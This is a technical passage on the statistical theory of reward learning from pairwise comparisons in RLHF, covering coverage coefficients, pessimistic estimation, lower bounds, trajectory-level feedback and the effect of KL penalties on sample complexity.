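Annotators sometimes rank $K$ responses instead of comparing two. The developers of InstructGPT split each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this estimate satisfies a bound of the same form, with $\Sigma$ averaged over all the pairs. Their bound for the estimate that uses the full likelihood of the ranking is larger by a factor of $K^2$, but they suspect their analysis is loose. The full-likelihood estimate is more efficient with enough data, and it had the smaller error in their simulations with rankings of four and nine responses.

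### Measures of coverage

A small value of $\lVert\Delta\rVert_\Sigma$ means the reward model is accurate on the compared pairs, but the policy may produce other responses. Suppose responses A and B each have a feature of their own, and a baseline response has neither feature. Annotators compare A with the baseline 990 times and B with the baseline 10 times, so $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01. If $\lVert\Delta\rVert_\Sigma$ is at most 0.1, the error in A's reward is at most $0.1/\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.1$, but the error in B's reward can reach $0.1/\sqrt{0.01} = 1$.

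In general, the error in the reward of any combination of features $u$ satisfies

$$|\Delta^\top u| \le \lVert\Delta\rVert_{\Sigma}\,\lVert u\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \lVert u\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

The first factor is the error on the data, and the second is how much the data magnify that error for $u$. A number used as the second factor is called a concentrability coefficient. Theorists use several, and their requirements on the data differ greatly.

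The most demanding coverage measure is the density ratio maximised over all policies, $\max_\pi C_\pi$, where $C_\pi$ is again the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the data. This maximum equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response under $\mu$. *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) calls it unreasonable to expect a fixed dataset to cover every candidate policy.

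The single-policy ratio, $C_{\pi^*}$, is the same ratio for the best policy alone. If the data contain the best response 10% of the time and the rarest response 0.01% of the time, the single-policy ratio is 10 and the ratio over all policies is 10,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, when the learner observes rewards directly, a finite single-policy ratio is necessary and sufficient for learning a near-optimal policy from fixed data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) also assumes a finite ratio, but for the best KL-penalised policy instead of $\pi^*$, so the data must cover every action the reference policy might take in the relevant states.

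When the reward is linear, the responses themselves need not appear in the data as long as their features do. The feature-space coefficient of a policy is

$$\Lambda(\pi) = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v \,\big\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector that the developer chooses. The average over prompts is inside the norm, so uncertainties on different prompts can cancel. If the best response has features of $(1,1)$ on half of the prompts and $(1,-1)$ on the other half, the average is $(1,0)$, and with $v=0$ and a diagonal $\Sigma$, the data need to cover only the first direction.

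The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of $\Sigma$ measures coverage in the least covered direction. Every direction $u$ satisfies $\lVert u\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \lVert u\rVert_2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, so a large $\lambda_{\min}$ means that the data cover every policy well.

| Measure | Definition | Responses or features that the data must cover | Method for which it suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
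| Ratio over all policies | $\max_\pi \max_{x,y}\, \pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ | every possible response | plain estimate |
| Single-policy ratio | $\max_{x,y}\, \pi^*(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ | every response of the best policy | pessimism |
| Feature-space coefficient | $\Lambda(\pi^*)$ | the best policy's average features, relative to $v$ | pessimism |
| Smallest eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ | every direction in feature space | plain estimate |

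The feature-space coefficient is at most the square root of the single-policy ratio when each pair has one response drawn from $\mu$ and another drawn independently from a second distribution, and $v$ is the average feature vector of that second distribution. A ratio of 100 therefore guarantees a coefficient of at most 10, and shared features can make the coefficient much smaller.

With a large enough smallest eigenvalue, a developer can simply maximise the fitted reward. The loss of the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ is at most the parameter error applied to the difference between the average features of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. This difference has length at most $2L$, so for $\lambda = 0$

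$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2L\,\varepsilon_n}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

But $\lambda_{\min}$ cannot be large when there are many features. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to the average squared length of the feature differences, which is at most $4L^2$, so the smallest of $d$ eigenvalues is at most $4L^2/d$. The factor $2L/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ is therefore at least $\sqrt d$, and the bound is of order $d/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ at best.

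### Covering differences between features

The vector $v$ may look like a technicality, but without it the feature-space coefficient can be infinite for a policy whose loss the data determine perfectly well. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so every comparison informs the developer about the second parameter and none about the first. The covariance matrix is

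$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $v = 0$, the coefficient of the first response, computed with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, is $\sqrt{1/\lambda + 1/(1+\lambda)}$, which is about 10 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 100 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. The error bound requires $\lambda$ to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the coefficient grows like $\sqrt n$. This growth cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $\varepsilon_n$, so the resulting bound does not shrink as $n$ increases. If $v$ is the feature vector of the second response, the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, which is at most 1.

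The first parameter adds the same amount to both rewards, so comparisons cannot determine it. The data therefore have to cover the difference between the best policy's features and a reference vector $v$. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

Annotators can compare two responses indirectly, through other responses, though this gives a less precise estimate of the gap between them. Suppose that responses share no features and that annotators compare A with B and B with C. These comparisons also determine the gap between A and C. If $k$ such links separate two responses and the annotators divide their comparisons equally among the links, the coefficient for the gap between the two responses is $k$, compared with 1 if all the comparisons were direct. With three links, the developer needs nine times as many comparisons for the same bound.

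### Pessimism

Pessimism lets a developer manage with coverage of the best policy alone. It starts from the set of all parameter vectors that are compatible with the data,

$$\Theta_n = \big\{\theta : \lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le \varepsilon_n\big\},$$

which contains $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner then evaluates each policy under the parameters in this set that are worst for that policy. Writing $u_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v$, this guaranteed value is

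$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta_n}\theta^\top u_\pi = \hat\theta^\top u_\pi - \varepsilon_n \lVert u_\pi\rVert_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The last step is to choose the policy with the highest guaranteed value, which is its estimated value minus a penalty. The penalty is large for policies whose features the data cover poorly.

In the example with 990 comparisons for A and 10 for B, suppose the estimated rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, and $\varepsilon_n = 0.1$. The penalties are 0.1 and 1, so the guaranteed values are 0.4 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for the baseline. A learner that maximises the estimated reward picks B, while a pessimistic learner picks A. Picking A loses 0.4 if B's true reward is 0.9, and picking B loses about 0.5 if B's true reward is 0.

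The guarantee for pessimism follows from the earlier decomposition of the loss into three terms, with the guaranteed value in place of the learned one. The gap between the two policies is still at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest guaranteed value. The error on the learned policy is now also at most zero, provided that $\Theta_n$ contains $\theta^*$, because a guaranteed value then never exceeds the true one. Only the error on the best policy remains. The estimate may underrate this policy by $\varepsilon_n\Lambda(\pi^*)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound (their Theorem 3.2) is therefore

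$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\varepsilon_n\,\Lambda(\pi^*),$$

with $\Sigma+\lambda I$ in place of $\Sigma$ in the definition of $\Lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero or shrinks like $1/n$, the loss is of order $\Lambda(\pi^*)\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$.

The plain estimate needs the data to cover the learned policy as well, and pessimism removes this condition. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$ on both sides, so if the data cover the best policy badly but a slightly worse one well, the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as the slightly worse policy. The theorem does not fix the exact size of the penalty, because $\varepsilon_n$ contains the unspecified constant $C$ and the bound $B$ on the true parameters.

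### Why the plain estimate can fail

In the four-response example of Theorem 3.9, the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 however large $n$ is. This result depends on a gap in coverage. The true parameters are $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$, and $v$ is zero.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | with response 2, $n-1$ times |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | with response 1, $n-1$ times; with response 3, once |
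| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | with response 2, once |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The $n-1$ comparisons between responses 1 and 2 concern only the second parameter, so all the information about the first comes from the single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better, but the annotator prefers response 2 with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, and in that case the estimate of the first parameter is positive. Adding the first feature to response 4 gives response 1, and adding it to response 3 gives response 2, so the learned reward ranks response 1 above response 4 and response 2 above response 3. The learner then picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. For large $n$ the expected loss is therefore at least about 0.27, well above the 0.1 in the theorem. The theorem is stated for every $n$ above 1, but its proof covers only $n$ above 500.

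The measures of coverage differ sharply here. The best response, number 4, appears in no comparison, so the single-policy ratio is infinite. But its features equal the difference between responses 1 and 2, which annotators compared $n-1$ times, so its feature-space coefficient is barely above 1. A finite density ratio is therefore not necessary when responses share features. Even in the two directions that the comparisons cover, the smallest eigenvalue is only $1/n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound for the plain estimate.

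As long as $\Theta_n$ contains the true parameters, a pessimistic learner avoids responses 1 and 2. Their guaranteed values cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, whereas response 3 has features of zero and so a guaranteed value of 0. The learner picks response 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. It switches permanently to response 4 once $\varepsilon_n$ is small enough to establish that the second parameter is positive. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example 100 times for each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500, and the results for both methods matched the theorem.

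### A lower bound for every method

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than pessimism when the feature-space coefficient is all that one knows about coverage. Consider all problems in which $\Lambda(\pi^*) \le \Lambda$, with $v=0$. If $d > 6$, $\Lambda \ge 2$ and $n$ is at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, then for some choice of features every method has a loss of at least

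$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

on the hardest of these problems, where $c$ is a constant (Theorem 3.10).

The construction has $d/3$ prompts with three possible responses each. Annotators compare the first and second responses only with the third. The second response appears in most of the comparisons and the first in a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of them. On each prompt, the first response is either better or worse than the second by a small amount $\Delta_0$. A learner needs roughly $1/\Delta_0^2$ comparisons involving the first response to tell which, and each prompt has about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ of them. If $\Delta_0$ is about $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, this is too few, and the learner guesses wrongly on a constant fraction of the prompts.

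The lower bound matches the upper bound in $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$. Halving the loss requires four times as many comparisons, as does keeping the same guarantee for a policy with twice the coefficient. But $\gamma$ appears only in the upper bound. All the rewards in the lower bound's construction are close to zero, where the logistic curve is steep, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the exponential factor is unavoidable or results from a loose analysis. Zhu and colleagues' statement that pessimism is optimal up to constants holds only if $\gamma$ is treated as a constant.

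### Rewards that are not linear

Zhu and colleagues extend their estimation bound to non-linear rewards, but the extended bound has a term that does not vanish with more data, and they leave removing it as an open problem. The difficulty comes partly from measuring errors in the parameters. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure errors in the predicted preferences and prove a bound that vanishes with more data.

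Their method works with any class $\mathcal G$ of reward functions, such as those a given neural network can represent. The learner finds the reward in $\mathcal G$ that makes the labels most probable, and keeps every reward in $\mathcal G$ whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the rewards it kept. This value is measured relative to the average reward under a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracting that average serves the same purpose as $v$.

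To define coverage, let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the distributions from which the two responses in each comparison come. For a candidate reward $g$ in the class, let

$$\Delta_g(y,y') = \big[r(y)-r(y')\big] - \big[g(y)-g(y')\big]$$

be the amount by which $g$ underrates $y$ relative to $y'$, leaving out the prompt. The coefficient for a policy $\pi$ is

$$C_{\mathcal G}(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{g\in\mathcal G} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_g(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_0,\,y'\sim\mu_1}[\Delta_g(y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

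It is large if some reward in the class predicts the comparisons in the data well and yet badly underrates $\pi$. Overrating does not count, because pessimism has already dealt with it. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le c\;\frac{C_{\mathcal G}(\pi)}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal G}(1/n)/\delta)}{n}}$$

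for any policy $\pi$ that one wants to compete with. Here $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the preference curve over the permitted gaps. The bracketing number $\mathcal N_{\mathcal G}(1/n)$ measures the size of the class, as the number of narrow bands needed to enclose every preference model in it. It is at most $M$ for a class of $M$ rewards, so making a finite class a thousand times larger adds only about 7 to the logarithm. For linear rewards the logarithm is of order $d$, up to a further logarithmic factor, and the theorem then recovers Zhu and colleagues' upper bound.

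If $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of responses that $\pi$ produces, the coefficient is zero. The learned policy is then at least as good as the reference, with high probability and for any amount of data. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend setting $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ to $\mu_1$, so that the learner does no worse than the policy that supplied those responses. This assumes that the learner knows the average reward under $\mu_1$ for each candidate. Estimating it from samples adds an error of order $1/\sqrt n$.

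The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to $\mathcal G$, so the approximation error is zero. A larger class makes this assumption more plausible, but it increases the bracketing number and can increase $C_{\mathcal G}(\pi)$. If $\mathcal G$ contains every possible function, the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another, and with $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$ the coefficient $C_{\mathcal G}(\pi)$ becomes $\sqrt{C_\pi}$, the square root of the density ratio.

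### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Annotators often judge a whole trajectory, which is a sequence of $H$ states and actions, such as a long conversation or a robot's attempt at a task. Two ratios measure how well the data cover the target policy's trajectories. The per-step ratio compares how often the target policy and the data visit each state-action pair. The per-trajectory ratio compares the probability of each complete trajectory under each.

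The per-trajectory ratio can be exponentially larger than the per-step ratio. Suppose there are two actions at each of 10 steps, the data come from a policy that picks between them with equal probability, and the best policy always takes the first. The per-step ratio is 2, but only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the best policy at every step, so the per-trajectory ratio is 1,024. Zhan and colleagues show that, for any horizon $H$, the per-trajectory ratio can be $C^H$ when the per-step ratio is $C$.

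They also prove that coverage of each step can be insufficient. Even when a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, there are problems with a per-step ratio of at most $C$ in which every method loses at least a constant times $\min\{C-1, 1\}$, however many comparisons it has. When the per-trajectory ratio is at most $C$, the corresponding lower bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$, and their upper bound nearly matches it for large $n$.

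Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They too assume that the reward of a trajectory is a sum over steps, with each step worth between 0 and 1. When the label for a trajectory is a noisy measurement of this total, their pessimistic algorithm loses at most

$$\tilde O\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{n}}\right),$$

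where $C_{\text{step}}$ is the per-step ratio for the best policy and the notation hides logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that a loss of $\epsilon$ can require on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. The known lower bound with a label for every step is $H^3/\epsilon^2$, so Ren and Xie put the price of having only one label per trajectory at a single factor of $H$. The result also needs a class of value functions rich enough for the algorithm's step-by-step calculations.

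The same rate holds for pairwise preferences, apart from constants that depend on the Bradley–Terry curve over the range of possible total rewards. These constants may be large. Zhan and colleagues point out that if these totals grow in proportion to $H$, the factor $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially in $H$.

The results of the two papers seem to conflict, probably because they make different assumptions about the data. Ren and Xie draw both trajectories in a pair from one policy, whose action at each step depends only on the current state. Zhan and colleagues allow two different distributions over trajectories and require only one of them to cover the best policy. To see how this can matter, suppose there are two steps, with actions $a$ and $b$ available at each, and the data contain only the trajectories $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$. Each action appears half of the time at each step, so the per-step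 ratio for $(a,a)$ is 2. But adding 1 to the reward of $a$ and subtracting 1 from the reward of $b$ at both steps raises the total for $(a,a)$ by 2 without changing the total for either trajectory in the data, so no number of labels can reveal the value of $(a,a)$. A policy that chose at random at each step, regardless of its first action, would also produce $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$, which would remove the ambiguity.

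Ren and Xie's improvement applies where different histories lead to the same state, as in many games and robot tasks. It does not extend to a language model that generates one token at a time if the state is the entire text so far. The probability of reaching the last state and choosing the last token is then the probability of the whole response, so the per-step ratio is at least as large as the per-trajectory ratio.

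It also depends on the rewards being summed over steps. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof whose every line must be correct. When the label records only overall success, they prove that any method may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for a task of $H$ steps, even with a per-step ratio of at most 2 and a deterministic environment. Almost all trajectories in the data fail, and a failure reveals little about which step caused it. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 trajectories to bring the expected loss below 1/8.

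Annotators could instead compare single actions, judging each by the total reward it would lead to if the best policy took over afterwards. Zhan and colleagues prove that the plain estimate then works without pessimism, as long as few states have actions almost as good as the best one. If every suboptimal action is worse by at least a fixed margin, the loss shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and all the actions available in those states. This type of comparison also avoids the exponential dependence on $H$ when single actions change the total reward only slightly. But annotators must be able to foresee how the best policy would continue, which is a strong assumption for long tasks.

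### The difficulty of computing a pessimistic policy

The worst case in $\Theta_n$ has the simple formula given above when rewards are linear, but no such formula exists for neural networks. The learner would instead have to search, for every candidate policy, through all the networks that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly calls an earlier method intractable for general classes. That method penalises a trajectory by the largest disagreement about its reward between any two plausible reward functions.

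Zhan and colleagues' reply is to replace the strict limit on the set of rewards with a price for fitting the data badly:

$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \Big\{ J(\pi; g) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[g(y)] - \nu \sum_{i=1}^n \log P_g(\text{label}_i) \Big\}.$$

Here $J(\pi;g)$ is the value of the policy under the reward $g$, $P_g$ is the probability that $g$ gives to a label, and $\nu$ is the penalty weight. One can then train a policy network to raise this quantity and a reward network to lower it by scoring the policy's responses as low as the comparisons allow. Both need only ordinary gradients estimated from samples. Zhan and colleagues base their confidence in this scheme on experiments with a similar method in reinforcement learning with observed rewards, and report no tests of their own. Their theorem assumes the exact solution of the original problem, which gradient training of the two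 networks may not reach.

Ren and Xie account for optimisation error more explicitly. Their algorithm updates the policy $K$ times, and their bound includes a term of $H^2/\sqrt K$ for stopping early. But before each update, the algorithm must exactly minimise an objective over all value functions and rewards in the chosen classes, so with neural networks most of the computational difficulty remains.

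Zhu and colleagues argue that developers already use approximate forms of pessimism. They cite conservative methods from reinforcement learning with fixed datasets, and a concurrent study by Shin and colleagues in which pessimistic training on a learned reward gave better policies. They also count the KL penalty that keeps InstructGPT close to its original model, the reference policy, because it discourages responses outside the training data. A KL penalty is only partly equivalent to pessimism, because it does not depend on how uncertain the reward is. It can approximate pessimism when the comparisons mostly involve responses that the reference policy tends to produce.

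## How a KL penalty changes the bounds

The KL penalty that keeps a trained policy close to the reference policy changes how the bound on the loss depends on the reward error. The bound is proportional to the error without the penalty, but the loss in the penalised objective is at most proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks faster as comparisons accumulate. However, the constant in this faster rate can grow exponentially as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls, and the rate does not apply to the loss in reward alone.

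### The loss as a divergence and as a variance

Let $r$ stand for the true weighted sum $r_w$ and $\hat r$ for the learned one. The best policy for the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the penalised value of an arbitrary policy $\pi$ on one prompt gives

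$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*_\beta$. So $\pi^*_\beta$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy $\hat\pi$ loses exactly

$$J_{w,\beta}(\pi^*_\beta) - J_{w,\beta}(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\big].$$

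This identity holds even if training stopped early. If training did reach the optimum of the learned objective, $\hat\pi$ has the same form as $\pi^*_\beta$ with $\hat r$ in place of $r$, and we can express the loss through the reward error $\Delta = \hat r - r$. Consider the policies that lie between the two,

$$\pi_s \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big((r+s\Delta)/\beta\big), \qquad 0\le s\le 1,$$

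and let $F(s)$ be the logarithm of the normalising sum of $\pi_s$. Its first derivative is the mean of $\Delta$ under $\pi_s$ divided by $\beta$, and its second derivative is the variance of $\Delta$ under $\pi_s$ divided by $\beta^2$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)$ works out as $F(0)-F(1)+F'(1)$. This is the remainder of a first-order expansion of $F$ around $s=1$, so it equals $F''(s)/2$ for some $s$. The loss on each prompt is therefore

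$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)}{2\beta}.$$

If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every prompt and response, the variance of its error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ and the loss is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change this variance, so if the largest and smallest errors on a prompt differ by $R$, the variance is at most $R^2/4$ and the loss is at most $R^2/(8\beta)$.

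*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) states the variance formula as an equality with $1/\beta$ in place of $1/(2\beta)$, but with that constant it is only an upper bound. Wu and colleagues repeat the proof and obtain an extra factor between 0 and 1. These differences do not affect the rates.

The loss is quadratic in the reward error because the penalised objective is smooth and flat at its maximum. A small reward error moves the policy only a small distance from the maximum, so the objective hardly falls.

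The earlier bound of $2\varepsilon$ still holds, because the penalty terms cancel in its derivation. The quadratic bound is smaller when $\varepsilon < 4\beta$, which means errors below 2 for $\beta = 0.5$ but only errors below 0.04 for $\beta = 0.01$.

### The three-response example with a penalty

In the example with responses A, B and C, the true weighted sums are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the learned ones are 0.65, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 0.5$.

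| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best penalised policy, $\pi^*_\beta$ | 0.310 | 0.379 | 0.310 |
| Learned policy, $\hat\pi$ | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 |

The divergence between the two policies is 0.0103, so the loss is about 0.005. The largest error in the weighted sum is 0.15, which gives a bound of $0.15^2/(2\times 0.5) = 0.0225$. The bound based on the range of the errors is 0.0056, which is close to the actual loss.

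The same reward error caused a loss of 0.1 without a penalty and 0.005 with one, but the two losses are not comparable because they measure different objectives. Measured by reward alone, the learned policy scores 0.534, the best penalised policy 0.538, and always answering with B 0.6. The penalty therefore lowers reward by 0.062 even when the reward model is perfect, and the loss of 0.005 does not include this reduction.

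A smaller $\beta$ brings the policy closer to B when the rewards are correct, but makes it more sensitive to errors in the rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalised loss is 0.027, about five times as large as at $\beta = 0.5$. The loss approaches 0.1 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

### From $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$

Reward errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so their squares shrink like $1/n$. Suppose two responses have a true gap of 1, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$. The best penalised policy gives the better response a probability of 0.88. After $n$ direct comparisons, the fitted gap has a variance of about $5.1/n$, and the average loss is about $0.53/n$, or 0.005 with 100 comparisons and 0.00005 with 10,000. Halving this loss takes twice as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many needed to halve a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$.

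With several objectives, the standard deviation of the combined error is at most the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations. If reward $i$ is within $\varepsilon_i$ of the truth, then

$$J_{w,\beta}(\pi^*_\beta) - J_{w,\beta}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\varepsilon_i\Big)^2.$$

For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, errors of 0.05 and 0.3, and a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.5$, the bound with the KL penalty is 0.0056, compared with 0.15 for the linear bound.

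### Coverage from a fixed dataset

The variance in the loss formula is taken under $\pi_s$, which differs from both the reference policy and the data distribution. The KL penalty limits how far $\pi_s$ can be from the reference policy. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, where $B$ now denotes the largest reward. Then every policy of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$ gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{B/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues point out for $B=1$.

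A variance is also the smallest mean squared deviation from any constant. Taking the average error under the reference policy as the constant gives

$$J_{w,\beta}(\pi^*_\beta) - J_{w,\beta}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{e^{B/\beta}}{2\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\Delta)\big].$$

This variance is half the mean squared error in the predicted gap between two responses drawn from the reference policy, so comparisons between such responses reduce it. The developer can then use the maximum likelihood estimate without pessimism.

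Wu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a fixed dataset (their Theorem 4). It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class of $M$ candidate rewards that contains the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plain estimate has a penalised loss of at most $\tau$ if

$$n \ge \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\; C\;\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{\tau}.$$

The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of a response pair's probability under the reference policy to its probability in the data. It equals 1 if both responses come from the reference policy. The formal definition uses the frequencies observed in the dataset, but the proof uses the distributions that generated the responses.

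Wu and colleagues call this condition single-policy coverage, but the policy the data must cover is the reference policy. In Zhu and colleagues' example of four responses, annotators never compare response 4, so the condition fails if the reference policy can produce it.

With a pessimistic method, it can be enough instead for the data to cover the best penalised policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that such a method needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\tau$ and to the single-policy coverage ratio, up to logarithmic factors. It also proves a lower bound showing that the dependence on the ratio is necessary. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same $1/\tau$ rate when the arguments of the KL divergence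 in the penalty are swapped.

### Coverage with a second round of data

Zhao and colleagues remove the factor $e^{B/\beta}$ by collecting comparisons twice. The developer first has annotators compare responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and trains an intermediate policy on it. Annotators then compare responses from the intermediate policy, and the developer fits the final reward to all the data. For a loss of order $\tau$ with high probability, the two rounds need on the order of

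$$n_1 \approx \frac{D^2 e^B}{\beta^2}\log\frac{N_{\mathcal R}}{\delta}, \qquad n_2 \approx \frac{e^B}{\beta\tau}\log\frac{N_{\mathcal R}}{\delta}$$

comparisons (Theorem 4.7). Here $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the covering number, meaning the number of reward functions needed to approximate every reward in the class closely. The factor $e^B$ comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, and Zhao and colleagues' corresponding theorem for numerical ratings has $B^2$ in its place.

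The coefficient $D^2$ measures coverage of the whole reward class. For any two rewards in the class, their squared difference on any response, after removing an arbitrary constant for each prompt, is at most $D^2$ times the average variance of their difference under the reference policy. For linear rewards, a reference policy designed for coverage can reduce $D^2$ to order $d$. A language model's reference policy is not designed this way, so its $D^2$ may be much larger.

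The first round must estimate the reward to within $\beta$ on every response. The intermediate policy then gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^4\approx 55$ of its probability under any $\pi_s$, so the second round collects data where the loss formula requires them. The coverage coefficient affects only the first round, whose size does not depend on $\tau$. With $D^2 = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and omitting shared factors, the first round needs 1,000 comparisons, while the second needs 1,000 for a target of 0.01 and 10,000 for a target of 0.001.

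Zhao and colleagues also analyse a different coverage condition, which limits the density ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Neither this condition nor the one on $D^2$ implies the other. The number of comparisons is still proportional to $1/\tau$ but is now multiplied by the coverage coefficient.

Their lower bound (Theorem 4.6) applies when $\tau < 1/256$ and $\beta < 1/4$. On some problem, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

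$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N_{\mathcal R}}{\beta\tau},\; \frac{\log N_{\mathcal R}}{\tau^2}\right\}$$

comparisons. The first expression is the smaller one when $\tau < \beta$. The penalty therefore speeds up learning only once the developer wants a loss smaller than $\beta$.

### The exponential price of a small β

For $B = 1$, the factor $e^{B/\beta}$ is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy comes close to this ratio when a rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. If the reference policy produces the rare response once in a million times, the penalised policy produces it about seven times in a million at $\beta = 0.5$, 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$.

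The condition in Wu and colleagues' Theorem 4 contains the square of this factor, $e^{2/\beta}$. With 1,000 candidate rewards, $\delta = 0.05$, $C = 1$ and a target loss of 0.01, it requires about 1.8 million comparisons at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 78 trillion at $\beta = 0.1$. Using the variance under the reference policy, as above, reduces $e^{2/\beta}$ to $e^{1/\beta}$, but the requirement is still exponential in $1/\beta$.

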